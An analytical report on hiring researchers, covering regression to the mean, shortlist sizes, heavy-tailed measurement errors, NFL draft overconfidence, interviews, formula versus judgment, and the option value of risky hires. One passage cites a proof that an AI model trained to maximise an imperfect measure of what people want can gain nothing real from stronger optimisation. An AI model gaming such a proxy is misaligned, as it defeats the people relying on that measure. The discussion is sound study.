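The calculations treat a group's total output as the sum of what its members produce, but in some markets a small advantage in quality wins almost all the sales. One reader of Daniel and Todd's review gave the example of economics textbooks, where almost nobody buys the tenth best. The author of the best textbook may be only slightly more skilled than the others, but a publisher still has good reason to want that author.

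Research differs from publishing because other people can build on the results. Another reader argued that little may be lost if a funder supports a scientist who is slightly worse than the best, because the best scientist can use the other's work. The best scientist may still get most of the citations, in which case citations would exaggerate the difference between the two for an AI safety group that wants a problem solved. If another group would have made the same discovery a month later, hiring the person who made it first is also worth much less than their output suggests.

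A star can also change what coworkers produce. Joo and colleagues cite evidence that some star scientists in biotechnology companies guard their knowledge and keep others from leading new work, and that coworkers' work can get worse after a star leaves. They also cite studies in which stars motivated their peers. A measure of individual output doesn't capture these effects, so a group should ask referees what happened to the people who worked with the candidate.

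In some jobs, the extreme outcomes are mostly bad. Huselid argues that many roles can destroy a great deal of value but few can create it. Someone who maintains the security of a research group's unpublished models can do little better than prevent every leak, while one serious mistake could do great damage. In such a job, accurate selection is valuable mainly because it avoids the worst candidates, and evidence about star performers is little help in deciding how much to spend on selection.

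## How can a hirer find the best few candidates with imperfect predictors?

If a few researchers produce much of the output, a group will want to hire those few. But the applicant with the highest score is rarely the one who would perform best. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a set of statistical notes, simulates how often the two coincide. With a correlation of .25 between score and performance, the top scorer is also the top performer 18% of the time among 10 people and 11% among 20. For the two to coincide half the time, the correlation would have to be about .78 with 10 people and .91 with 100, and no hiring method comes close to that.

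### Why extreme scores regress

An applicant's expected performance is the validity times the score, so it is always closer to average than the score is. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

In *Why the tails come apart*, Gregory Lewis shows that if you plot applicants' scores on the horizontal axis and their performance on the vertical axis, the dots form a tilted ellipse. An ellipse has no corner at the top right, where an applicant with both the highest score and the best performance would be, so the best performer usually scored some way below the top scorer.

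The best performer may not have one of the highest scores on a predictor, because other qualities matter too and many more people have very good scores than extreme ones. Suppose performance is the sum of two unrelated and equally important qualities, reasoning and persistence. In a population with 10 people four standard deviations above average in reasoning, more than 400 will be three above. The most persistent of the 10 will be about 1.5 above average in persistence, for a total of 5.5. The most persistent of the 400 will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. But if a hirer knows only their reasoning scores, each of the 10 still has a higher expected performance than each of the 400.

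Lewis also pictures score and performance as two arrows and uses the angle between them to predict performance. At 60 degrees, someone four standard deviations above average on the score is expected to be two above average on performance. The cosine of the angle is the correlation, though Lewis calls it the share of variance explained. The correlation in this example is therefore .50, so the score explains a quarter of the variance in performance rather than half.

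Regression to the mean also affects later rounds of testing. If a test has a reliability of .50, an applicant who scored 2.5 standard deviations above average should score only about 1.25 above on an equivalent second test. A group that follows a take-home test with a supervised session should expect its finalists to do worse in the session even if they were all honest, so a moderate drop is not evidence of cheating.

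The order of the top few candidates predicts little about which of them will perform best. Among 100 applicants, the best score is on average only 0.36 standard deviations above the second best. If the predictor has a validity of .30, the top scorer would outperform the runner-up about 53% of the time.

### How wide a shortlist should be

Take someone whose performance would be y standard deviations above average. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the chance that this person scores above a cut-off c is

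chance = Φ((ry − c) / √(1 − r²))

where r is the validity. Averaging this over everyone in the top 1% of performers gives the chance that a top performer makes the shortlist.

| Share of applicants shortlisted | Validity .30 | Validity .50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 52% |
| 20% | 48% | 71% |
| 30% | 61% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% |

If a screening method has a validity of .30, a group that shortlists a tenth of its applicants loses more than two thirds of the top performers. To keep four out of five of them, it has to shortlist half of its applicants. In summer 2026, MATS forwarded about 600 of its 2,200 applicants to mentors. If its screening had a validity of .30, it would have rejected about 40% of the applicants who would have performed in the top 1%.

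A wide shortlist helps only if the group then has a better way to choose from it. At a validity of .30, 3% of the people in the top tenth of scores are top-1% performers. That is three times the rate among all applicants, but a person picked at random from the list would still almost never be one of them.

### More applicants or a better predictor

On average, the best of 10 applicants scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 scores 2.51, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24. Multiplying these scores by the predictor's validity gives the top scorer's expected performance.

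| Applicants | Validity .30 | Validity .40 | Validity .50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.62 |

Going from 10 applicants to 100 helps as much as raising validity from .30 to .49, which few employers could manage by improving their tests. Going from 100 to 1,000 helps only about as much as raising validity from .30 to .39. A group with a handful of applicants should therefore advertise more widely first, while one with hundreds has more to gain from better tests than from more advertising. A better test also helps more in a large pool, because the effects of validity and pool size multiply.

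All this assumes that the added applicants are as good as the original ones. Suppose a group has 10 applicants and a wider advertisement attracts 90 more, who would perform half a standard deviation worse on average. With a validity of .30, this difference lowers the newcomers' average score by only 0.15 standard deviations. The top scorer will usually be a newcomer because there are so many of them, and the expected performance of the hire falls from 0.46 to about 0.32 standard deviations. The larger pool no longer helps once the newcomers are about a third of a standard deviation worse.

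If the group knows where applicants came from and how people from each source usually perform, it can avoid this loss by requiring a higher score from applicants from the weaker source. Few small organisations have such records. The problem may be getting worse, because chatbots have made it easy for people to apply for jobs that don't interest them much.

### Screening in stages

Most groups can't give every applicant a long test, so they start with a quick screen. Suppose 100 people apply for one post. A quick reading of CVs has a validity of .20, a work-sample test has a validity of .45, and the two scores are uncorrelated. The group tests the applicants with the best CVs, then hires either on the test score alone (a system of successive cut-offs) or on a weighted total of both scores. The table shows how the results change as the group tests more applicants.

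| Applicants tested | Chance a top-1% performer passes the screen | Expected performance, hiring on the test alone | Expected performance, hiring on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 44% | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 71% | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.13 | 1.23 |

The harshest screen discards 78% of the top performers, but the average quality of hires falls much less. This is because the group would seldom have identified the best person even if it had tested everyone, and the other candidates with good CVs are reasonable substitutes. If output is heavy-tailed, losing top performers matters more, and the harsh screen is worse than these averages suggest.

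Testing only the half of applicants with the better CVs, then hiring on the total of CV and test scores, works almost as well as testing everyone. If the group tests everyone but ignores the CVs, it does worse than if it had tested only that half, because it discards information it already had.

personnelSelectionUtility's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* compares the two systems for 500 applicants and 100 posts. In one system, everyone takes an ability test, two questionnaires and a structured interview, at $1,000 each, and the employer hires on the total. In the other, everyone takes the test and questionnaires for $100, the top quarter have a $900 interview, and the employer hires the best 80% of those. The weighted total gave an expected performance of 0.586 and cost $500,000. The staged system gave 0.570 and cost $162,500.

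The gap in performance is unreliable because the staged figure comes from only 1,000 simulated hires and has a random error of about 0.03. Calculating the staged figure directly gives about 0.54. With the guide's SDy of $60,000, the weighted total is then worth about $280,000 more per year than the staged system across the 100 hires. The staged system is still better if people stay for one year, but not if they stay for two. Its weakness is that the cheap stage does most of the selecting, while the interview, the best single predictor after the ability test, rejects only one person in five.

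Refused offers reduce the gain under either system. In the same guide, the average score of those hired falls from 1.40 to 1.30 if 30% of candidates refuse and the better ones are somewhat more likely to refuse (a correlation of −.20 between quality and acceptance). A group should keep its next few candidates informed until someone has signed.

### When the errors are heavy-tailed

So far, selecting more strictly has always improved the expected hire. This depends on the errors in the scores following a bell curve or something similar. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a very large error than from outstanding ability.

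Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this for AI training, where a model learns to maximise an imperfect measure of what people want. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. The proof applies equally to hiring if an applicant's score is true performance plus an error, and the employer takes everyone above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected performance of those selected falls back to the *average of all applicants* under these conditions:

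- Performance and error are independent, and performance has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two errors is extremely large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Log-normal and power-law errors qualify.
- Performance has a sufficiently thinner tail than the error. The chance of performance above t, multiplied by t to some power greater than 1, must become negligible compared with the chance of an error above t.

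They also proved the opposite for thin-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve. With these errors, if performance has no upper limit, the expected performance of those selected rises without limit as the threshold rises.

Even when errors are thin-tailed, it matters whether they are independent of performance. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, performance follows a bell curve, and only people within one standard deviation of the average have errors in their scores. The highest scorers are then mostly ordinary people with lucky scores, so stricter selection eventually stops helping. The paper says their expected performance approaches the average as selection gets stricter, but it actually approaches one standard deviation above average, because people at the upper edge of the noisy group need less luck to score highly.

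*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) studies the same problem in companies that survive repeated rounds of competition. In its model, half the companies are skilled and score 1 plus luck, while the others score 0 plus luck. If luck has an extremely heavy tail (a Cauchy distribution), 67% of the top 38% of scorers are skilled, but only 53% of the top 3% are. If luck follows a bell curve, the figures are 74% and 92%.

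Citation and download counts can contain errors of any size, unlike marks on an ordinary test, which have a maximum. For example, one paper may attract thousands of citations because it happened to introduce a popular dataset. Secret use of an AI agent has a similar effect, since it produces a few very high scores unrelated to the applicant's ability.

A skewed measure is not always a problem, however. In the physicist model described earlier, a paper's citations are the scientist's ability multiplied by luck, and both are roughly log-normal. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of two roughly normally distributed variables without changing anyone's rank, so scientists with more citations still have higher expected ability, even at the very top.

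The best protection is to use several measures whose errors are unrelated. An applicant who got lucky on one task is unlikely to be as lucky on three others. Denrell and colleagues proved that if luck is independent in each round of selection, every round raises the share of skilled companies, however heavy the tail. A group can also cap how much any single result contributes to the total score, but if true performance is heavy-tailed, a cap will hide some real differences between the very best.

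### Whether predictors still work at the top

Even with well-behaved errors, a predictor could stop predicting performance among very strong applicants if ability matters for creative work only up to a threshold, as some psychologists have proposed. Wai and Brown (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* and found little consistent support for such a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one were small, and the reported thresholds differed.

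The most direct evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which gave 13-year-olds the SAT, a test designed for people about to enter university. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability. Over 25 years later, those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or a very high income.

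Better education does not fully explain the difference. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people from the top 1% and found that, at each level of degree, those with higher maths scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues found that 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before age 13 were about as successful by their mid-30s as former graduate students from leading American science and engineering programmes.

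These studies could detect differences at the top because the test was hard enough for the children who took it. Nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum at 17 or 18. Lubinski and Benbow add that researchers need large samples, rare achievements as outcomes, and decades of follow-up. A hiring study with 30 people and a five-point rating scale meets none of these conditions, so if it finds no relationship among strong candidates, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

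The results are far from showing that a hirer can pick out the best researcher. They come from comparing large groups of children from the general population, whereas research applicants have already passed many rounds of selection. Even among people in the top 0.01%, achievement varied widely. In two such groups that Lubinski and Benbow describe, 24% and 39% had a peer-reviewed publication, and 7.5% and 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university. Part of the reason is that many had chosen careers outside research, such as law, medicine or business.

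Statistical methods designed to find top performers may not improve selection much. *Analyzing Extreme Cases* (Theys, 2022) tested *quantile regression*, which can estimate how a predictor relates to the top of the performance range and not just to the average. In three samples of workers who had taken personality tests, it described these relationships in more detail than ordinary regression, but it was about as useful for deciding which tests to use and how to weight them. For a small research group, harder tasks and a second independent test are likely to help more than a different formula.

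## Are people overconfident when they pick stars?

A hirer is overconfident if their forecasts are more extreme or more certain than the evidence justifies. Most employers never find out whether they are overconfident, because they don't see how the people they rejected would have performed. Professional sport offers a better test. Each year, teams in American football's National Football League (NFL) take turns choosing new players in a draft, with the previous season's worst team going first. Teams have watched these players for years and spent days testing them. The order of the picks is public, and so are the later careers of the players each team chose and passed over.

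In *The Loser's Curse*, Massey and Thaler (2012) used the NFL draft to test whether experts still overrate their own judgment when a lot of money is at stake. They expected this because people tend to make forecasts that are too extreme, and experts become more overconfident as they gather more information. Another reason was the *winner's curse*, which means that when several buyers compete, the one who most overrates the prize tends to win. If five research groups assess the same candidate and make independent errors, the most enthusiastic group overrates the candidate by 1.16 standard deviations of error on average.

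### What teams pay to choose early

Teams can trade their turns, or "picks". For example, a team might give up the 4th pick in return for the 12th and the 31st. Massey and Thaler collected trades from 1983 to 2008, assumed that both sides of each trade were worth the same, and fitted a curve to 313 trades of picks from the same year:

value of pick t = exp(−.146 × (t − 1)^.698)

The 10th pick is worth 51% as much as the first, and the 32nd, the last in the first round, is worth 20% as much.

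These 313 trades are not independent judgments. In 1991, Mike McCoy, a part-owner of the Dallas Cowboys, drew a similar curve to describe how teams had traded over the previous few years. It spread through the league as staff changed jobs, and teams began using it to set the terms of new trades. An early mistake about the value of picks could therefore have become standard in later trades.

### What the players were worth

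Massey and Thaler compared these prices with each player's *surplus value*, which is the value of his performance minus his pay. Surplus matters because the league caps each team's total spending on players, so a team that saves money on one player can spend it on another.

To put a price on performance, they estimated how veterans' pay depended on their performance over the previous five years. They used players in their sixth to eighth years, who had been free to negotiate with other teams. On average across positions, a player who never started a game was worth $0.9 million a year, a regular starter $4.8 million, and a player chosen every year for the Pro Bowl, the all-star game, $8.2 million. They then applied these values to 17,155 seasons from players' first five years after the draft and subtracted what the players had earned.

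First-round players produced an average surplus of $1.02 million a year, compared with $1.17 million for second-round players. The earliest picks performed best, but pay fell faster than performance from one pick to the next, so surplus rose through most of the first round and peaked near the start of the second. Yet teams valued the first pick of the draft about four times as much as the first pick of the second round.

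A simpler test leaves out money. Massey and Thaler considered 8,526 possible trades of one first-round pick for two later ones worth no more on the price list. Together, the two later players started an average of 5.4 more games per season than the first-round player, usually with no fewer Pro Bowl selections. The better of the two alone started 0.83 more games than the first-round player, with no fewer Pro Bowls on average. This last comparison assumes the team can soon tell which of its two players is better.

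They also found that a player started more games in his first five seasons than the next player chosen at his position only 52% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. This is compatible with real skill at scouting, because neighbours in any ranking are nearly equal. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the top scorer outperformed the runner-up only about 53% of the time. The 52% suggests overconfidence only because teams give up so much to move up the order. The 221 players whom teams traded up to get did no better than other players chosen at the same point.

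### Overconfidence or a taste for superstars?

Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, found the same pattern in the drafts of 2013 to 2023 but questioned what it means. Massey and Thaler judged picks by their average surplus, but Brill and Wyner showed that the prices make sense if teams value the chance of getting an elite player.

Suppose the first pick has a 20% chance of becoming a superstar and each of two later picks has an 8% chance. The chance that at least one of the later picks becomes a superstar is 15%. A team that cares only about finding a superstar should keep the first pick, even if the other two would produce more surplus on average.

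Massey and Thaler had tested a version of this objection. They doubled the value of the seven or so players a year whom everyone agreed were the best, and surplus still rose through the first round. When they instead raised every player's value by 50%, surplus fell by about 20% over the round, while the price of picks fell by about 75%. Teams would therefore have to value superstars very highly to justify the prices. Brill and Wyner accept that overconfidence could also explain the prices. We can't tell from trades alone whether a team overrates its chance of finding a superstar or knows the odds and values superstars very highly.

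The choice of statistic also affects how much the top picks appear to be worth. *NFL Draft Modelling* (2025) estimated the value of picks in two ways. Minimising squared errors made value drop sharply after the first few picks, while minimising absolute errors spread it more evenly. The first method estimates the average outcome, which a few stars pull up, and the second estimates the median, which is unaffected by how good the stars are. The average is the better measure for an employer that cares about total output.

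A preference for stars can be reasonable in research because output is heavy-tailed, but heavy tails also make overconfidence more expensive. Suppose output is log-normal with a σ of 1, and one candidate scores a standard deviation higher than another. If scores correlate .30 with log output, the higher scorer's expected output is 35% greater. A hirer who believes the correlation is .70 will expect twice the output, and may pay twice the salary.

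A good record of picking stars is also weak evidence of skill. Paine reports in *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft* that teams whose picks turn out better or worse than their draft position predicts tend not to repeat the result. He therefore calls the draft an efficient market. This contradicts Massey and Thaler less than it seems to, because Paine asks whether any team can consistently choose better than draft position predicts, while they ask whether teams give up too much to move up the order.

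### How early picks get extra chances

People can remain overconfident after they choose. *A Rolling-Horizon Stochastic Optimization Framework for NBA Franchise Management* (2026) cites Staw and Hoang's study of professional basketball, which found that players chosen earlier in the draft got more playing time and stayed with their teams longer, after controlling for performance. One explanation is the *sunk-cost* bias, in which people stick with a choice because they have already invested in it.

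*From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) points out that a new player's minutes partly reflect the opportunities the team provides, and that a model can predict draft order accurately while reproducing the teams' past biases. This makes it harder to check whether a team chose well. If football teams also favour their early picks, games started will exaggerate how good those players are, and Massey and Thaler will have understated how much teams overvalue them. A research group can make the same mistake by giving its most sought-after hire the best project and the most computing, then treating the results as proof that it chose well.

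### Confidence from a meaningless interview

Unstructured interviews have low validity, but many employers assume they at least do no harm. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested this assumption with 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. They also knew the student's earlier grades, which the researchers told them were the best statistical predictor. Most then predicted a second student's average without an interview.

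The students' predictions correlated .31 with actual grades after an interview and .61 without one. Earlier grades alone correlated .65, so the students would have been more accurate if they had used those grades as their predictions. Dana and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy after interviews to *dilution*, in which irrelevant details lead people to rely less on good information.

In the second half of the interview, some interviewees secretly gave meaningless answers, choosing yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. None of these interviews broke down, and the interviewers found them about as useful as the others.

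| Type of interview | Correlation of predictions with grades | Rated usefulness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | .29 | 3.12 |
| Closed questions, honest answers | .20 | 3.00 |
| Closed questions, meaningless answers after the break | .42 | 3.31 |

The differences in the table are not statistically significant, so meaningless answers didn't clearly help. But they didn't reduce interviewers' confidence either. The study did not measure whether people are more confident with an interview than without one.

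Dana and colleagues call the tendency to find a coherent story in almost any answers *sensemaking*. They describe a job candidate who impressed a panel with her composure after arriving 25 minutes late. She had been told the wrong time and thought she was early, but nobody on the panel asked.

The evidence that interviews do harm is weaker than the evidence that they create false confidence. In a second experiment, Dana and colleagues showed 64 students recorded interviews. The students' predictions correlated .28 with grades after an interview and .26 without one, so the interviews did no harm. Earlier grades were a weaker predictor for these interviewees (.37), so there was less useful information for the interviews to dilute. The first experiment also had only seven semester averages to predict, so its correlations could be quite different with other interviewees. Research groups seldom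 have a predictor with a correlation as high as .65, so a bad interview probably does them less harm.

False confidence appeared in both experiments. In the second, 19 of the 32 students who watched an entirely random interview thought the answers were genuine. When the researchers described the first experiment to another 169 students, 57% expected better predictions after a random interview than after none.

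Part of the appeal of interviews may come from faith in the interviewer. *Applicants' Faith in Recruiters' Intuition Predicts Process Favorability* (Sinclair, 2023) found that people who trusted recruiters' intuition more also viewed unstructured interviews more favourably. *The illusion of validity* found that people who put more effort into writing interview questions thought the questions were more valid, though the questions were no better. Letting people choose from a list of ready-made structured questions made them more willing to accept such questions, and employers could easily do the same.

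### Managers who overrule a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied hiring decisions at 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. Staff turnover was the companies' main problem, since half of the workers who left had stayed no more than 99 days. After the companies introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

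Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager went against the test. They counted every pair in which the manager hired someone with a worse rating and passed over someone with a better one, and divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose four green, five yellow and one red applicant compete for one job. A manager who hires a yellow applicant passes over four better-rated people. The most the manager could pass over is nine, by hiring the red applicant, so the exception rate is 4/9, or 44%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

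Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, new hires stayed in the job for about 6% less time when the manager's rate of overruling the test was one standard deviation higher. If managers overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have hired better workers.

Some applicants whom managers had passed over were hired later, which allowed a more direct check. These green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the companies that recorded output per hour, workers hired by managers who made more exceptions did not produce more, so higher productivity did not make up for the shorter stays.

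Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had refused would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The results were similar in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. The study also can't separate overconfidence from favouritism, since a manager might knowingly hire a weaker applicant they liked. The result is an average, so not every exception was necessarily a mistake.

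### Combining scores by formula or by judgment

Psychologists have compared formulas with human judgment since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. Dana and colleagues summarise the results as showing that formulas nearly always do at least as well as people. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis of such comparisons by Kuncel and others.

One advantage of a formula is that it gives each score the same weight every time, while a person may be swayed by a charming answer one day and a famous university the next. Suppose a formula has a validity of R, and a hirer's overall judgment correlates c with the formula's result. If the part of the judgment that departs from the formula has a validity of v, then

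validity of the judgment = cR + v√(1 − c²)

With the 2022 validities, a formula that combines an ability test and a structured interview has a validity of .46. If the hirer's judgment correlates .70 with that formula and the departures from it are only noise, the judgment has a validity of .32. For the judgment to match the formula, the departures would need a validity of .19. A hirer whose departures are that accurate would do better to score them separately and add them to the formula, which would raise its validity to .50.

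A small group doesn't need to estimate the best weights for test and interview scores. If it puts the scores on the same scale and adds them, their combined validity is .45, compared with .46 using the best weights.

### When judgment adds something

A formula can't account for facts that nobody included in it. Meehl called these facts "broken legs", because a formula might predict that someone will go to the cinema tonight when they have just broken a leg. He argued that if people were good at spotting such exceptions, they would beat formulas overall. Dana and colleagues reply that this treats all errors as equally important. An interviewer who makes several small mistakes but catches one disastrous candidate might still be worth having.

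In research hiring, a referee's credible report that a candidate invented data should outweigh any total score. A group can allow for such cases by listing in advance the kinds of fact that justify an exception, and excluding hunches such as "something felt off".

Judgment is also more useful when an expert assesses the work itself. Hoffman and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to skilled jobs, and cite evidence that reviewers of scientific proposals notice things that CVs and other quantitative measures miss. In the MATS data, human reviewers' scores predicted mentors' ratings better than a count of skills on CVs did. A sensible approach is to have experts score each piece of evidence and use a formula to add up the scores.

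### Keeping score

Hirers can test their confidence by writing down specific, checkable forecasts before they make an offer, such as "an 80% chance that she will finish a project we would publish within a year". If a group makes that forecast for 20 hires, about 16 should succeed. If only 10 do, the group was almost certainly overconfident, because accurate forecasts would lead to 10 or fewer successes less than 1% of the time. This check needs far fewer people than estimating a selection method's validity, though a single setback that ruins several projects would make it less reliable.

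Interviewers should score candidates before they talk to each other, so that their errors can cancel out, as they can when answers in a structured interview are scored separately. If three interviewers' scores each have a validity of .30 and correlate at .50, their average has a validity of .37. If talking first raises the correlation to .90, the average has a validity of only .31, and the interviewers' agreement makes them more confident than they should be. A discussion can still bring out a fact that one interviewer missed, so interviewers should meet after scoring and record who changed a score and why.

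Finally, the group needs to follow up on the people it rejected. Massey and Thaler suggest that academia may be one of the few fields besides sport where employers can easily do this, because researchers' later work is public. Every year or two, a research group could compare the work of candidates it hired despite their lower total scores with the work of the higher scorers it passed over. Someone who doesn't know which candidates the group hired should judge the work. The comparison will still favour the hires somewhat if the group gave them better mentors or more computing than they would have had elsewhere.

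## When is a risky candidate worth hiring?

Suppose a research group is choosing between two candidates for one post. One has done similar work for years, and her referees agree about her. The other taught himself the field and has one brilliant project but little else to show. Even if the group expects slightly better work from the first, the second may be the better hire, because an employer can keep the people who turn out well and dismiss those who don't, as the economist Edward Lazear explained in *Hiring Risky Workers* (1998). Uncertainty then has value, as it does for the owner of a stock option, who profits if the share price rises and can let the option expire if it falls.

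### A five-year example

Suppose the experienced candidate would produce work worth 10 a year, or 50 over five years. The self-taught candidate would produce either 14 or 2 a year with equal probability, so his average is 8. Both would earn the same. After one year the group knows how much he produces, and if it is 2, the group replaces him with a safe hire who produces 10.

The group can expect the risky candidate to produce 8 in the first year. In each of the next four years, it has either a star who produces 14 or a replacement who produces 10, for an average of 12. The five-year total is 8 + 48 = 56, which is 6 more than the safe hire would produce.

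That advantage disappears if the group loses 12 each time it dismisses someone, because it would have to do so half the time. A loss of 12 is more than the value of a safe hire's work for a year, but three losses alone could add up to it: six months with the post empty (5), severance pay (4), and mentors' time spent training the replacement (3).

Competition for a proven star has a similar effect. If rivals' offers force the group to pay a star 3 more a year, the risky hire is worth no more than the safe one. At 4 more a year, the risky hire is worth only 48, because after pay a star brings the group no more than a safe hire would, and the group has still had a weaker first year.

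### What raises the value of a gamble

The example generalises. Let g be how far the risky candidate's average falls short of the safe hire (2 above), and a the distance from that average to either outcome (6). If the person stays T years, the group needs L years to learn the truth, and dismissal costs D, then

advantage of the risky hire = ½(T − L)(a − g) − gL − ½D

The advantage therefore grows with the spread of outcomes and the years remaining, and shrinks the longer the group takes to learn. The table varies one factor at a time.

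| Change to the example | Advantage over a safe hire |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Outcomes of 17 or −1 | 12 |
| Outcomes of 11 or 5 | 0 |
| A ten-year stay | 16 |
| A two-year stay | 0 |
| The group knows after six months | 8 |
| The group knows after two and a half years | 0 |
| After a year, the group judges correctly only 75% of the time | 0 |

The last row matters most for research, where a year's results depend a lot on luck. A group that wrongly dismisses a quarter of its stars and keeps a quarter of its weak hires gains nothing by hiring risky candidates. Uncertainty about a candidate is valuable only if the employer will later find out how good they are, and a long trial reveals only part of that.

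If output is heavy-tailed, a risky candidate can be worth hiring even when most such candidates fail. Suppose a candidate has a one in ten chance of producing 40 a year and otherwise produces 4. The average is 7.6 a year, lower than before, but the five-year total is 59.6. The group can reach that total only if it is willing to dismiss nine out of ten such hires.

A textbook chapter, *Sorting & Investing in Employees*, gives a similar example from banking. A predictable banker produces £200,000 a year, while a risky one is equally likely to produce £500,000 a year or lose £100,000. Each costs £100,000 a year. Over ten years, the predictable banker earns the bank a net £1 million and the risky one an average of £1.9 million, assuming the bank dismisses her after a year if she loses money. The example leaves the post empty after a dismissal. If the bank instead hires a predictable banker for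 the other nine years, the average rises to £2.35 million.

According to the chapter, managers who see this example typically reject its conclusion and say they would hire more cautiously. They may expect to be blamed for a bad hire, so a gamble that is good for the employer can be bad for them. The chapter suggests that employers avoid punishing managers for hiring mistakes, or let less cautious people decide. Employers should still hold managers responsible for acting on a mistake once they see it.

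### Probation in the utility formula

The standard formula for the value of selection assumes that employers keep everyone they hire. In 1994, De Corte extended it to employers that dismiss weak performers after a probationary period. Sturman and Judge applied this method to the company that hired 20 secretaries a year, assuming it would dismiss anyone who performed more than one standard deviation below average. Under that rule, a company that hired at random would dismiss about 16% of its recruits, and the average performance of those who stayed would be 0.29 standard deviations higher than that of all recruits.

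Dismissal partly substitutes for a better test. For a group that hires the top tenth of its applicants and dismisses no one, raising the test's validity from .30 to .45 improves the hires by 0.26 standard deviations. If the group also dismisses people by the rule above, the improvement among those who stay is only about 0.20, because the better test rejects some people the group would have dismissed anyway.

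*Utility Analysis for the Probationary Selection Decision to Obtain a Fixed Quota* (De Corte, 1997) covers employers that need a certain number of successful employees and replace those who fail. Its examples suggested that the standard formula generally overstates how much value a test adds in this situation. Replacing employees who failed usually produced more value than hiring a single group and keeping those who succeeded, though not always after later gains were discounted.

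### Evidence from professional sport

If Lazear is right, employers should pay extra for uncertain workers, but only when those workers can't easily leave. Bollinger and Hotchkiss (2003), in *The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers*, tested this on American baseball players other than pitchers from 1987 to 1993. They compared the pay of players whose performance was similar on average but varied by different amounts from season to season. A major league player can't negotiate with other clubs until he has six years of service.

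Among players tied to a club, those whose variance was one standard deviation above average earned 7% more. The premium was 8.6% for those who had never been traded. For players free to negotiate with any club, the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant, as the theory predicts.

This is fairly weak support. The estimates for tied and free players differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, so the data don't clearly show that a club's hold on a player matters. A club can also know that a player is erratic, so large swings in his results from year to year don't mean that his ability is unknown. Bollinger and Hotchkiss found no premium in a player's first two seasons, when clubs know least about him, though they point out that clubs then have too little data to measure variance. Players also can't negotiate their pay in the first three years, so early salaries are poor evidence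 of what clubs think an unknown player is worth.

Uncertainty can also count against a candidate. Employers who can't judge someone well tend to assume they are average for people with a similar background, which economists call *statistical discrimination*. In *Uncertainty, Hiring, and Subsequent Performance*, Hendricks, DeBrock and Koenker (2003) compared the order in which NFL teams drafted players with how those players later performed. They concluded that both statistical discrimination and option value influence teams' choices.

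Suppose two candidates both score two standard deviations above average on a test, but the test has a validity of .50 for people with a conventional background and .30 for people with an unusual one. Their expected performance is then 1.0 and 0.6 standard deviations above average. Now suppose the group will learn exactly how good its hire is, and can then switch to a replacement who performs at 0.5. Expected performance in later years rises to 1.15 for the conventional candidate and 0.93 for the unusual one. The option to replace the hire nearly halves the gap between the candidates but doesn't close it, so the test's lower validity for the unusual candidate isn't by itself a reason to prefer them.

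### Interviewing people to learn about them

Hiring an unfamiliar kind of applicant also helps an employer judge similar applicants later. A group that has never hired a self-taught researcher can't know whether self-taught researchers do well there. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a CV-screening algorithm that takes the value of this learning into account. They used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their CVs, and it hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

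Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017. The standard algorithm ranked applicants by their predicted chance of getting and accepting an offer if interviewed. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for applicants whose characteristics were rare in the data, so if two people had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one it had less information about higher. The researchers then ran both algorithms on nearly 40,000 later applications, updating each with the results of its choices.

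| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

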